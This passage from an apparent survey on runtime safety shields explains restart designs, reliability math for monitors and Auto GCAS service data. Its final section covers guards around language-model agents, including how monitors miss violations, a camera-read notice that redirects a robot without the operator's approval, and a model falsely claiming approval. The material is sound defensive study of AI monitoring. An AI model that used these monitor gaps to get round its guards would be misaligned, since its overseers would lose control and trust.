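A shield can't return the plant to safety while its own program is down. The usual remedy for a crashed program is a restart, and *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* shows how to do one safely on a single ordinary processor. When a control cycle fails to finish on time, a watchdog restarts the whole system, and the processor loads a clean copy of the operating system, the controllers and the shield from read-only storage. During the restart, the actuators hold the last command they received.

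Every command must therefore be safe to hold for one control cycle, of length *c*, plus one restart, of length *r*. The design uses a set of states from each of which the backup has a command that satisfies three conditions:

1. After time *c*, the plant is in the set again, in case nothing has gone wrong.
2. If the actuators hold the command for *c* + *r*, the plant is in the set again when the restart ends.
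3. The plant stays in the safe set throughout.

The shield applies the same three conditions to each command from the untrusted controller. For example, say the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a cycle takes 50 milliseconds and a restart takes 250 milliseconds. Without restarts, the car could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared if it was at least 41.6 metres from the wall. Allowing for a restart increases that minimum distance to 49.8 metres.

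In the earlier calculation, no distance was safe for the car if half-second outages recurred forever, because the untrusted controller could send new commands during each outage. With this design, the car can survive any number of restarts, because the only command in force during a restart is one the shield has already checked. The backup must run at least once between restarts.

The team tested the design on a simulated inverted pendulum and a bench-mounted model helicopter with two rotors. They cut the start-up time from seconds to under 250 milliseconds, mostly by skipping steps that the control software didn't need. Computing the helicopter's set took four hours on a laptop. The team injected seven kinds of fault. Missing, late or extreme commands from the untrusted controller required no restart, because the shield used the backup instead. A task that monopolized the processor, one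 that locked the communication port, a frozen operating system and a reboot all caused restarts, but both plants stayed safe. The team concluded that Simplex on a single board would have handled only the faults in the untrusted controller, while the version with dedicated hardware would have handled all seven.

A longer restart shrinks the set and can empty it. With a two-second restart, the car would need about 116 metres before it could accelerate. The team proposed starting one processor core with just enough software to run the backup, which would control the plant while the rest of the system loads.

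### Restarting when an intruder may be in control

An intruder who has taken over the software can keep it running and prevent the watchdog from detecting anything. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, therefore restart the system on a schedule. After every restart, the system uses the plant's current state to calculate a new interval. Romagnoli and colleagues' drone also reloads its software on a schedule, but at fixed intervals.

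Immediately after a restart, the network and debugging connections are off, so nobody outside can interfere. The backup controls the plant while another program looks for a safe interval δ until the next restart. If a restart takes time *T*, the interval must meet three conditions:

1. Whatever commands an intruder sends, the plant stays in the safe set for δ + *T*.
2. From any state the plant could then be in, the backup can keep it in the safe set for a further stated period.
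3. By the end of that period, the plant is in a recoverable set that the designers calculated beforehand.

The system sends δ to a separate timer, turns the connections back on and starts the main controller. The timer accepts one setting per restart and has no other input from the processor, so an intruder can't postpone the next restart. If no interval meets the conditions, the connections stay off and the backup stays in control while the search continues.

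With a restart time of 0.4 seconds, a car 100 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second could run normally for 1.27 seconds. At 50 metres and the same speed, no interval is safe, so the backup brakes. Two seconds later, the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, and an interval of about 0.18 seconds is safe. If the car stops within 38 centimetres of the wall, no interval will be safe again, and the backup will keep it there.

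Abdi and colleagues compared the laboratory helicopter with a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 degrees Celsius. The longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds, about an hour and three quarters, for the warehouse. They estimated that the main controller would run about 64% of the time on the helicopter and more than 99% of the time in the warehouse.

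They also attacked the real helicopter's software. One attack killed the main controller, another replaced its sensor readings, and the third switched off the rotors as soon as each protected period ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but under the third attack it spent nearly all its time restarting or recovering and made no progress.

Some plants would need restarts too often for this method. Abdi and colleagues suggest that restarting on a fixed schedule can still help these plants, though without a guarantee, and that the benefit depends on how an attack develops. A restart every 20 minutes keeps interrupting an attack that needs an hour of preparation, but if attacks usually succeed soon after the system starts, each restart gives the intruder another good opportunity. In one of their examples, attacks tended to succeed about 30 or 350 seconds after the start. Restarting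 every 20 seconds kept the accumulated chance of damage higher for several minutes than it would have been without restarts.

### What a restart cannot cure

A restart reloads the original software, including its flaws, so an intruder may get in again the same way. After each restart, Abdi and colleagues' system created and ran its tasks in a different order, which makes an attack harder to repeat.

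An accidental flaw can also cause the same failure again if the input that triggered it is still there. On Ariane 5, the horizontal speed would have overflowed the same 16-bit number after a restart. A shield that crashes whenever it reads a certain sensor value will restart, read the value and crash again. This violates the requirement that the backup run at least once between restarts.

Restarting doesn't repair a burnt-out processor or a broken sensor. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* assumes reliable hardware. It also assumes that the backup and the decision logic stop producing output when they fail. If a fault changes their output instead, the watchdog won't trigger a restart.

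### Restoring the shield's memory

A restart also erases the shield's working memory. For many shields this hardly matters, since the sensors supply all the data they need. In the restart design on the single processor, the shield loses its record of the last command, so it can't predict where the plant will be when the next command takes effect. It uses the backup for one cycle, after which it has a record of the last command again.

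A shield needs a longer memory to enforce rules about the order of events. Abate and colleagues use a monitor that moves between a finite number of states as events occur, and they define the backup's region in terms of both the plant's state and the monitor's state. For example, a tank at high pressure might be recoverable only if an operator has already approved opening a valve.

Such a valve may open only after an operator approves, each approval covers one opening, and the operator may cancel an unused approval. The monitor has to remember only whether an unused approval exists, but it can record one that doesn't exist or lose track of one that does.

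| Events so far | What goes wrong | Monitor's memory | Next request to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | The monitor restarts in its initial state | Not approved | Wrongly blocked |
| Approve, open | The monitor restores a copy saved before the opening | Approved | Wrongly permitted |
| Approve, cancel | The monitor misses the cancellation | Approved | Wrongly permitted |

Restarting in the initial state is cautious for this rule, but it would be dangerous for the rule "after a leak alarm, keep the valve shut until an inspector approves". That monitor's initial state is "no alarm", so a restart during a leak would let the valve open.

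A monitor that detects it has missed something can keep a list of possible states, as the monitor for the landing aircraft did. After a gap, the valve's monitor lists both "approved" and "not approved" and keeps the valve from opening because opening is not allowed in one of those states. When it next observes an approval or a cancellation, only one state remains. If the designer knows how often operators approve and cancel, the monitor can assign probabilities to the two states. But even a small chance of opening the valve wrongly may be too much when asking the operator again takes ten seconds.

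To shorten the gap, the monitor can regularly save a checkpoint of its memory to storage that survives a restart. Afterwards it loads the latest checkpoint and replays any events recorded since. If the monitor records an approval as used before the valve opens, a crash between the two steps wastes the approval, but if it records this afterwards, a crash can let one approval open the valve twice. Because the monitor's memory changes, it can't be kept in read-only storage, which protects the software in the restart designs. An intruder might therefore add a false approval to the checkpoint, and the restart would restore it.

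In 1974, Edsger Dijkstra described a way to recover without a saved copy. He called a system self-stabilizing if it returns to correct behaviour from any state within a finite number of steps, without having to detect that anything is wrong. His example was a ring of machines in which exactly one at a time should be allowed to move.

In a small version, three machines each store a number from 0 to 3. The first may move when its number equals the last machine's, and its move adds one to its number, with 3 going back to 0. Each of the others may move when its number differs from the previous machine's, and its move copies the previous machine's number. Suppose a fault leaves the numbers at 0, 2 and 1. The second and third machines may both move, which is an error. If the second goes first, the numbers become 0, 0 and 1, and only the third may move. If the third goes first, they become 0, 2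 and 2, and only the second may move. Either way, one move removes the error, and it doesn't return unless another fault occurs.

The valve's monitor has the same property once it receives an event. An approval sets its memory to "approved" and a cancellation sets it to "not approved", whatever was there before. The operator's console could repeat the current status every second to limit how long an error can last. The monitor may still be wrong until the next message arrives, so after a restart the valve should stay shut until then.

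Other monitors can't correct themselves like this. Nothing in later events would remind a monitor of the rule "never open the valve again after a leak" that a leak had occurred. Abate and colleagues' monitors also have a "violated" state that they never leave. If a memory error puts a monitor there by mistake, it will report a violation for ever. (A monitor for a language-model agent can get stuck in the same way if it records a blocked request as though the agent had carried it out.)

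### Handing control back

Once Abate and colleagues' shield rejects a plan, it finishes the stored one and then leaves the backup controller in charge permanently. This is simple and safe, but the plant loses its better controller after a single mistake, which may be harmless. Most other designs return control to the better controller and need a rule for when to do so.

One common rule is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for taking control and returning it. Suppose a faulty controller heats the warehouse by half a degree a minute, and the backup takes over at 29 degrees and cools it at the same rate. If control returns at 28.9 degrees, the backup takes over 150 times an hour, compared with seven or eight times if control returns at 27 degrees.

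A noisy sensor can defeat hysteresis, because a single false reading of 27 degrees would return control to the untrusted controller too early. A minimum dwell time for the backup, say five minutes, prevents this. It should delay only the return to the untrusted controller, since the backup must be able to take over at any moment. The lower threshold is still necessary, because on a hot day the room might be at 28.8 degrees after five minutes.

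Neither rule checks whether the cause of the failure is gone. If the fault is in the untrusted controller, this may not affect safety, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that controller. In one of the helicopter tests, the controller kept sending extreme commands in the wrong direction. The shield switched to the backup when those commands became dangerous and returned control once the helicopter was safe again, although the controller was still faulty.

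Recovery needs more care if the fault was in the shield or in a sensor it uses, because the safety margin that seems to justify returning to normal operation may be false. The shield then needs separate evidence, such as a self-test or agreement with other sensors. An intermittent fault takes many checks to rule out. If it shows up in one check out of ten, three checks will all miss it 73% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that below 5%. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an illustrative level of confidence for a related decision, which is when a self-driving car may treat another driver's intention as settled. They warn that any such threshold is only as good as the calibration of the estimate behind it.

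If the cause of the failure persists, control can pass back and forth indefinitely, as it did with the helicopter whose attacker returned after every restart. Each return also exposes the plant again to anything the guarantee doesn't cover, such as a disturbance beyond the stated bound. A designer can limit the number of returns or double the waiting time after each failed one. If the first wait is five minutes, doubling makes eight failed returns take more than 21 hours instead of 40 minutes, which gives somebody time to investigate. The backup must be able to run the plant for that long. A warehouse's backup probably can, but a drone's would have to land before the battery ran out.

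## How likely is a shield to work when it is needed?

Reliability engineers call an occasion when a system has to prevent an accident a "demand". Suppose a car's learned controller and its shield each fail on one in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates to conclude that both fail together on one in a million demands is correct only if the demands on which the controller fails are no harder than usual for the shield.

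### Why the probabilities don't multiply

Suppose that 1% of demands come in thick fog, and that the controller and the shield each fail on a tenth of those demands but never in clear weather. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent of each other, both fail on one foggy demand in 100, or one in 10,000 of all demands. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low.

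Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two "channels", A and B, either of which can make the system safe:

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here *p*_A and *p*_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. In the fog example it is 0.000099, which is nearly all of the probability that both fail. If the controller failed only in fog and the shield only in low sun, they would never fail together and the covariance would be negative.

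Experiments have repeatedly shown that separately built programs do not fail independently. A second program can still help a great deal, but engineers rarely know the covariance for a particular pair, because it depends on how hard every kind of demand is for each program.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's way round this problem began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly claim that its design was "perfect", meaning it had no fault that could ever cause a critical failure.

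For the simple channel, they therefore ask how likely it is to be imperfect instead of how often it fails. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. If A works, it makes the system safe, and if B is perfect, B does.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A.
3. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, the same in fog as in sunshine. For someone who already knows both probabilities, A's failure on one demand is no evidence about B's perfection, so multiplying them is correct.

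Writing *q*_B for the probability that B is imperfect, this gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*_A × *q*_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ of demands, or one in 100,000.

That figure is an average over possible designs. Imagine that 100 equally skilled teams each build and verify such a shield, and one team makes a mistake. The 99 sound shields never fail, while the flawed one, on the cautious assumption, fails whenever the controller does. If a manufacturer puts one design in every car, either none of its shields has a design fault or all of them have the same one.

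A program that has been proved to meet its specification may still be imperfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat proofs as evidence for a small *q*_B and consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, though they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such numbers.

Aviation's record doesn't establish how likely software is to be free of faults. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* offers two explanations for why software has not caused crashes. The industry's verification may leave less than a one-in-a-billion chance that the software is imperfect, or it may leave a one-in-10,000 chance, with the enormous amount of testing ensuring that any remaining faults rarely matter. Rushby says he does not know which is true.

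### When the assessor's doubts are linked

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid if both are known, but an assessor has to estimate them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that the assessor's beliefs about the two will not be independent. If channel A fails in a test, the assessor may suspect that the problem is harder than she thought, and so also trust channel B less.

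In a made-up example, the assessor thinks it equally likely that the engineers understood the hazards well or badly. If they understood them well, A's failure probability is 0.0001 and B's probability of imperfection is 0.001. If they understood them badly, the figures are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of the products is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice the product of the averages.

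Littlewood and Rushby anticipated this problem and proposed collecting all the shared doubts, such as misunderstood requirements, into one extra probability *C*. If a shared fault exists, they assume that the system is certain to fail. The bound becomes approximately

*C* + *p*_A × *q*_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, in line with a recommended limit on such claims in the British nuclear industry. With that value, the total in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵.

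Littlewood and Povyakalo offer another reply, which requires only separate beliefs about each channel. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, however her doubts about the two channels are related. But this leaves up to a 15% chance that the system's failure probability is higher, with no indication of how much higher.

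Testing cannot easily reduce the doubt about perfection. A long run without failures could mean that a program is perfect, or that it has a fault that almost never matters. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability below some tiny limit ε. The bound becomes

ε × (1 − *q*_B) + *p*_A × *q*_B,

where *q*_B is now the probability that B isn't even quasi-perfect. The first term does not include *p*_A because B's rare failures might fall on exactly the demands that defeat A.

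Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. A limit ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails in that time. With the earlier figures of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², however, it makes the bound for the whole system about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times as large as before. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The limit therefore has to be well below the failure probability engineers want for the whole system.

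### The price of needless interventions

In a nuclear power station, both channels wait for a demand. A shield's controller works all the time, and only the monitor can raise an alarm. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby use rates per hour and count both kinds of error:

risk per hour ≤ *c*₁(*M*₁ + *F*_A × *q*₁) + *c*₂(*M*₂ + *F*_B × *q*₂).

The first part covers missed interventions. Each causes a loss of *c*₁, *F*_A is the rate at which the controller violates the safety property, and *q*₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation. The second part covers needless interventions, which cause a loss of *c*₂ each. The probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it intervene needlessly is *q*₂, and *F*_B is the rate at which a monitor with such a fault does so. *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the rates of missed and needless interventions due to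 parts that the monitor and controller share, such as sensors.

Suppose a controller violates the property once in 10,000 hours. Its monitor has a 1% chance of having a fault that makes it miss needed interventions, and a 1% chance of having one that makes it intervene needlessly. With the second fault, it intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours. Shared parts cause one missed intervention in a million hours and no needless ones. The upper bounds are then 2 × 10⁻⁶ missed interventions per hour and 10⁻⁴ needless ones. Needless interventions contribute more to the risk unless a missed one is at least 50 times as harmful.

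A monitor can miss a violation only when one occurs, but it can intervene needlessly at any time. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is low enough to reduce missed interventions substantially. To limit needless interventions, they want a chance of about one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely intervene. The formula doesn't cover what happens after the alarm, so a backup that fails after a correct alarm is a further risk.

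Two incidents show how the errors can arise. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could have warned the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably there to prevent false warnings.

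In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset them because it was receiving roll rates above 40 degrees per second. The rates were real, but the monitor's designers had considered such rates implausible and took them as a sign of a faulty data connection. The monitor met its specification, so proving its code correct would not have prevented the reset. Littlewood and Rushby recommend choosing the properties to monitor directly from the system's safety case. For the A340, that could have been the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

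### Faults that wait for the next test

All these formulas concern design mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity, but a perfectly designed shield can still have a latent fault, such as a broken relay in its brake circuit. The fault stays undetected until somebody tests the relay or a demand exposes it.

If such faults occur at a rate λ and somebody tests the shield at intervals of *T*, the chance of a fault in any one interval is about λ*T*. On average the fault begins halfway through the interval and lasts for the other half, so the fraction of time for which the shield is broken is about

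λ*T*/2.

This approximation holds when λ*T* is small, each test finds any fault present, and repair takes no time. The table uses a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one fault every 11 years. The last column adds the unavailability to the 1% chance of imperfection and multiplies the sum by the controller's failure probability of 10⁻³. This assumes that the relay is no more likely to be broken when the controller fails than at other times.

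| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance that controller and shield both fail on a demand |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.044 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A month | 0.0037 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A day | 0.00012 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the shield is tested yearly, it is more than four times as likely to be broken as to be badly designed, so further work on its proof would do little good. If it is tested daily, almost all the remaining risk comes from the design.

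Testing more often does not always help, because the test itself may take the shield out of service. A daily test that does so for one minute makes the shield unavailable 0.07% of the time, nearly six times the 0.012% due to latent faults. A car can avoid this problem by running the test while parked.

The covariance matters again when there are two redundant relays. If a mechanic tests both on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. The average chance that both are broken is then (λ*T*)²/3, or about 0.0026, whereas multiplying their average unavailabilities gives 0.0019. Testing them six months apart reduces the chance to about 0.0016 with the same relays and number of tests.

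### Monitors with known error rates

A monitor can also make errors when nothing in it is broken. According to Al-Eryani, a 2026 paper by Sylvester Kaczmarek, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops*, treats the monitor as a sensor with random errors. Kaczmarek derives a bound on the probability of failure over a limited period from three measurements: the rate of missed detections, the rate of false alarms and the distribution of detection delays.

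A simplified calculation, which is not Kaczmarek's own formula, shows why the measurements matter. Suppose a vehicle gets into danger once in 100 hours, and its monitor misses 1% of the dangers and detects another 2% too late for the backup to help. Over 1,000 hours the vehicle can expect ten dangers, each with about a 3% chance of getting past the shield, so the chance of at least one failure is about 26%. The length of the period matters too, since over 10,000 hours the chance rises to about 95%. As with missed deadlines, an average delay would not be enough for this calculation, because it doesn't give the share of dangers detected too late.

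*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) assumes a maximum probability, at each step, that the shield's verifier would accept an unsafe command, and a probability η that the safety argument made at design time does not hold. The chance of any failure is then at most η plus the sum of the maximum probabilities for all the steps. This bound is valid even if the errors are related, but like the guarantee for Lederer and colleagues' filter, it weakens with every step.

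False alarms also add up over repeated checks. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for proofs that depend on some measure of danger falling on average as the system runs. The monitor keeps the probability of any false alarm across all its checks below a chosen limit. Only experiments support its ability to detect real violations. A guarantee about false alarms is weak evidence of protection by itself, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

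Models of random error become unreliable when errors persist. If a monitor misses an obstacle in 1% of checks and the errors are independent, it will miss the obstacle three times in a row once in a million. If mud on the camera causes the misses, the second and third checks are likely to miss it too. Measured error rates also apply only to conditions like those of the measurement, and Al-Eryani argues that an adversary has no error rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that even an accurate false-alarm rate can be a poor guide to a monitor's value. One of their robot monitors raised false alarms in only 2.3% of successful attempts, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good.

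### What machine-checked proofs cover

A small *q*_B needs strong evidence that the shield's design is right. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, provide some for switching shields. They proved a general rule in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. An engineer who applies the rule chooses a condition *M* under which the untrusted controller may run, and a condition *G* from which the backup can take over safely. She then has to prove three things:

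1. At the start, the plant is safe and either *M* or *G* holds.
2. While the untrusted controller runs, with at most a time τ between checks, the plant stays safe, and *M* or *G* holds whenever the controller stops.
3. From any state in which *G* holds, the backup keeps the plant safe however long it runs.

The rule then guarantees that the whole system is safe. In their example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop short of a wall, and it can brake as hard as it can accelerate. For *G*, they require that the vehicle has used no more than half the available distance and is slow enough to stop in the other half. With 80 metres available and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle can have travelled at most 40 metres and be moving at no more than 20 metres per second. The untrusted controller can be anything that respects the acceleration limit. The team reports that trying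 to prove the example safe was crucial in revealing how often the monitor had to check.

This theorem applies to a model, and the real brakes may be weaker than the modelled ones. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, takes a model that engineers have proved safe and derives a monitor that checks whether the real plant's behaviour fits it. As long as the behaviour fits, the proof also applies to the plant. VeriPhy, a later set of tools that Mitsch and Platzer helped develop, extends the chain of proofs to the machine code that runs on the processor. Neither can correct a false sensor reading, and once the plant stops fitting the model, the backup may already be unable to keep it safe.

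NASA's Copilot, the monitor generator from Goodloe's group, shows how many separate links such a chain can have. One of its monitors checks whether a planned manoeuvre will keep two aircraft a safe distance apart, typically five nautical miles.

| Link | Evidence | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Automatic proofs of properties it should have, such as giving the same answer from either aircraft's point of view; some others needed a human-guided proof | These properties capture what safety requires |
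| The C code matches the specification | A tool proves that each small function does what a separately generated contract requires | Computer arithmetic behaves like exact arithmetic |
| The machine code matches the C code | A verified compiler, on the processors it supports | On other processors, the ordinary compiler is correct |
| The monitor gets the data it needs | Analysis of the schedule, and experiments | It samples often enough to see every important change |
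| The response makes the aircraft safe | Depends on the application | The backup works from wherever the alarm leaves it |

Random tests found several bugs in early versions of the generator, and another tool found a division by zero in a monitor's code. Goodloe regards responding to an alarm as one of the hardest problems and warns that a safe backup may be as difficult to build as the controller it replaces. If multiple monitors raise alarms at once, their responses could also conflict.

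### Breaking the shield on purpose

Engineers can test a shield by fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault and observe whether the shield detects it and keeps the plant safe. They might cut a sensor wire, flip a bit in memory, delay a message or stop the clock. Fault injection can test whether a watchdog will notice a dead processor in time, which proofs about software don't show.

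The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. An outage may do no harm on an empty road, so a useful test crashes the shield when the car has just enough room for the watchdog to react and the brakes to stop it.

Fault injection can also measure how many latent faults a self-test would find. In the table above, daily tests reduced unavailability to 0.00012 because they found every fault. If they find only 90%, and the other 10% wait for a yearly inspection, average unavailability rises to about 0.0045, nearly 40 times as much, and almost all of it comes from the faults the daily tests miss. To show with 95% confidence that a self-test finds at least 99% of faults, an engineer would have to inject about 300 faults, and the test would have to find them all.

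That figure holds only if the 300 faults are a random sample of those that occur in service. Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and the designers of the Qantas A330's computers had not thought of repeated spikes. The injected faults also won't include a design error that nobody suspects.

The test equipment also limits what a result can show. A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects the real computer to a simulation of the physical system it controls. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note that such a rig can provide evidence about real code, devices and timing, but cannot by itself establish how the system behaves in the field. They propose that a claim about a deployed system should be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. Under that rule, a thousand well-timed injections would support only a weak claim about a car if nobody had checked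 the simulated brakes against real ones.

Tests may also measure something other than the shield. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports that a robot control system with a safety supervisor completed 92% of its missions on such a rig under combined attacks and environmental faults. A mission can succeed with a failed supervisor if no danger arises, or fail because the supervisor correctly stopped it. Measuring the shield's reliability would require a separate count of missed and needless interventions.

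### The service record of Auto GCAS

Auto GCAS, the shield that pulls an F-16 away from the ground, has been in service since 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it compares the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map and flies the recovery itself if the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground.

Its designers ranked their priorities: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. They therefore put avoiding needless interventions ahead of avoiding missed ones, which makes sense for a fighter that often flies low on purpose and usually has a competent pilot. A system that kept interrupting low-level flight would also tempt pilots to switch it off. Defence Blog reports that pilots can override the system.

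In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were a random sample of the ones needed in service, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in every 560 times it is needed. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recoveries without a failure. But test pilots choose their dives, so the sample may contain too few of the unusual situations in which real accidents happen.

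*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and ten people over the F-16's remaining life, so the number of people saved has already passed the forecast. Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easier to accept when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot might have pulled up a second later.

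AFRL says that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, which would leave one in 50. Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in such an accident in 2001, in a jet that didn't have the system. The commander of George's former squadron told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

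The saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS works in real emergencies, but calculating its failure probability also requires a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. With 11 saves, it would have worked on 11 of 12 demands if it had failed once, and on 11 of 11 if it had never failed. Calculating a rate of needless recoveries would require a count of those recoveries and of the hours flown. The system has also changed during its service. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the squadron that first tested it later tested fixes for problems found in the field. Each fix may improve the shield, but the flying hours before it are evidence about a slightly different version.

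## Does any of this hold for guards around language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a function, such as "send this report to this address" or "delete this file". A guard intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows, changes or blocks it. The model is the untrusted controller, and the plant is whatever the tools can affect.

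Some guards apply fixed rules, such as a list of addresses that may receive reports. Others use a classifier, a learned program that scores how safe something looks, and block anything below a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies how to set such a threshold for a model's text. It uses labelled examples to limit either false alarms or missed detections, and the limit holds if new cases resemble the examples.

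The number of failures the monitor catches depends on the quality of the score. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions to maths problems, monitors that used a specially trained checker caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used the model's own confidence in its words caught about half.

### Four differences from a physical shield

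The car's shield could predict where the car would be a tenth of a second later, but nobody has equations that predict how a company's email, databases and staff will behave. A guard therefore usually compares a request with its rules and with earlier events. It doesn't calculate a recoverable set, so it can permit an action that is safe when taken but leads to a violation later. Suppose an agent may open a port in a firewall for maintenance but must close it within ten minutes. If the guard permits the opening and the tool that closes the port then breaks, the agent will violate the rule whatever the guard does.

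A guard's usual backup action is to refuse. Where doing nothing is always safe, refusing is a better backup than the car's brakes, because every safe state is also recoverable and the guard doesn't need to look ahead. But once the agent has left a job half done, as in the firewall example, refusing its next request doesn't make the situation safe.

"Safe" also means something different for a tool call, whose safety often depends on what somebody has authorised, whereas a car is safe if it doesn't hit the wall. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera reads a notice that redirects deliveries to Station 103. The new route involves no collision, but the operator never approved it. The paper's guard checks each action against a mission the operator has digitally signed, while a separate gate checks physical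 safety.

Such a guard can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote down. In an early test, the AuthGuard-R gate let a robot return to base because the mission left out the condition that the robot's battery had to be low. The gate rejected the same action once the mission included that condition.

Independence is harder to get in software than with separate sensors and circuits. The guard's code may be separate from the model, but both usually depend on the same framework, the software that carries messages between the model and its tools. The guard may also rely on the model for evidence. Ferrando (2026) points out in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

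### One guard in detail

Ferrando's guard, AgenticRV, works with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and with two protocols: MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects them to other agents. It handles a tool call in five steps:

1. An adapter holds the call and turns it into a standard record.
2. Each monitor receives only the parts of the record that its rules need.
3. Each monitor returns a verdict, which the system translates into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error".
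4. A policy combines the verdicts, for example by blocking the call if any mandatory monitor rejects it.
5. The adapter releases, replaces or suppresses the call and records the outcome.

The main test used an agent that responds to computer incidents. It can save a checkpoint, apply a repair and send a report to outsiders. One monitor allowed a repair only if an approval had arrived within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. It also blocked reports labelled secret, but it never received their text. The other monitor received only the text and destination of each report.

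| Monitors in use | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Approvals and checkpoints | 2 | 0 |
| Report contents | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The first monitor by itself missed a report sent to an unlisted address and a secret report with the wrong label. The second missed one repair that had no approval and another whose approval was too old.

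Ferrando scripted all these requests, so the table shows that the two monitors work together, but it doesn't measure how often they would stop a real agent's mistakes. A small language model chose the actions in four further runs, one for each scenario, and the guard responded correctly in all four. No monitor failed during any of these tests. A minimal workflow took about 0.2 milliseconds without the guard and 1.3 milliseconds with the guard and one monitor that answered immediately, which is still far less time than a call to a language model usually takes.

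Another experiment changed the information that reached a monitor enforcing a rule that each report needed approval for its own incident. When the records left out which incident each event belonged to, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. When it received reporting requests but no approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. Ferrando proves that a monitor can answer exactly only if histories that need different answers produce different observations. The same limit applied to Al-Eryani's phone network, where a safe history and an unsafe one could produce identical measurements.

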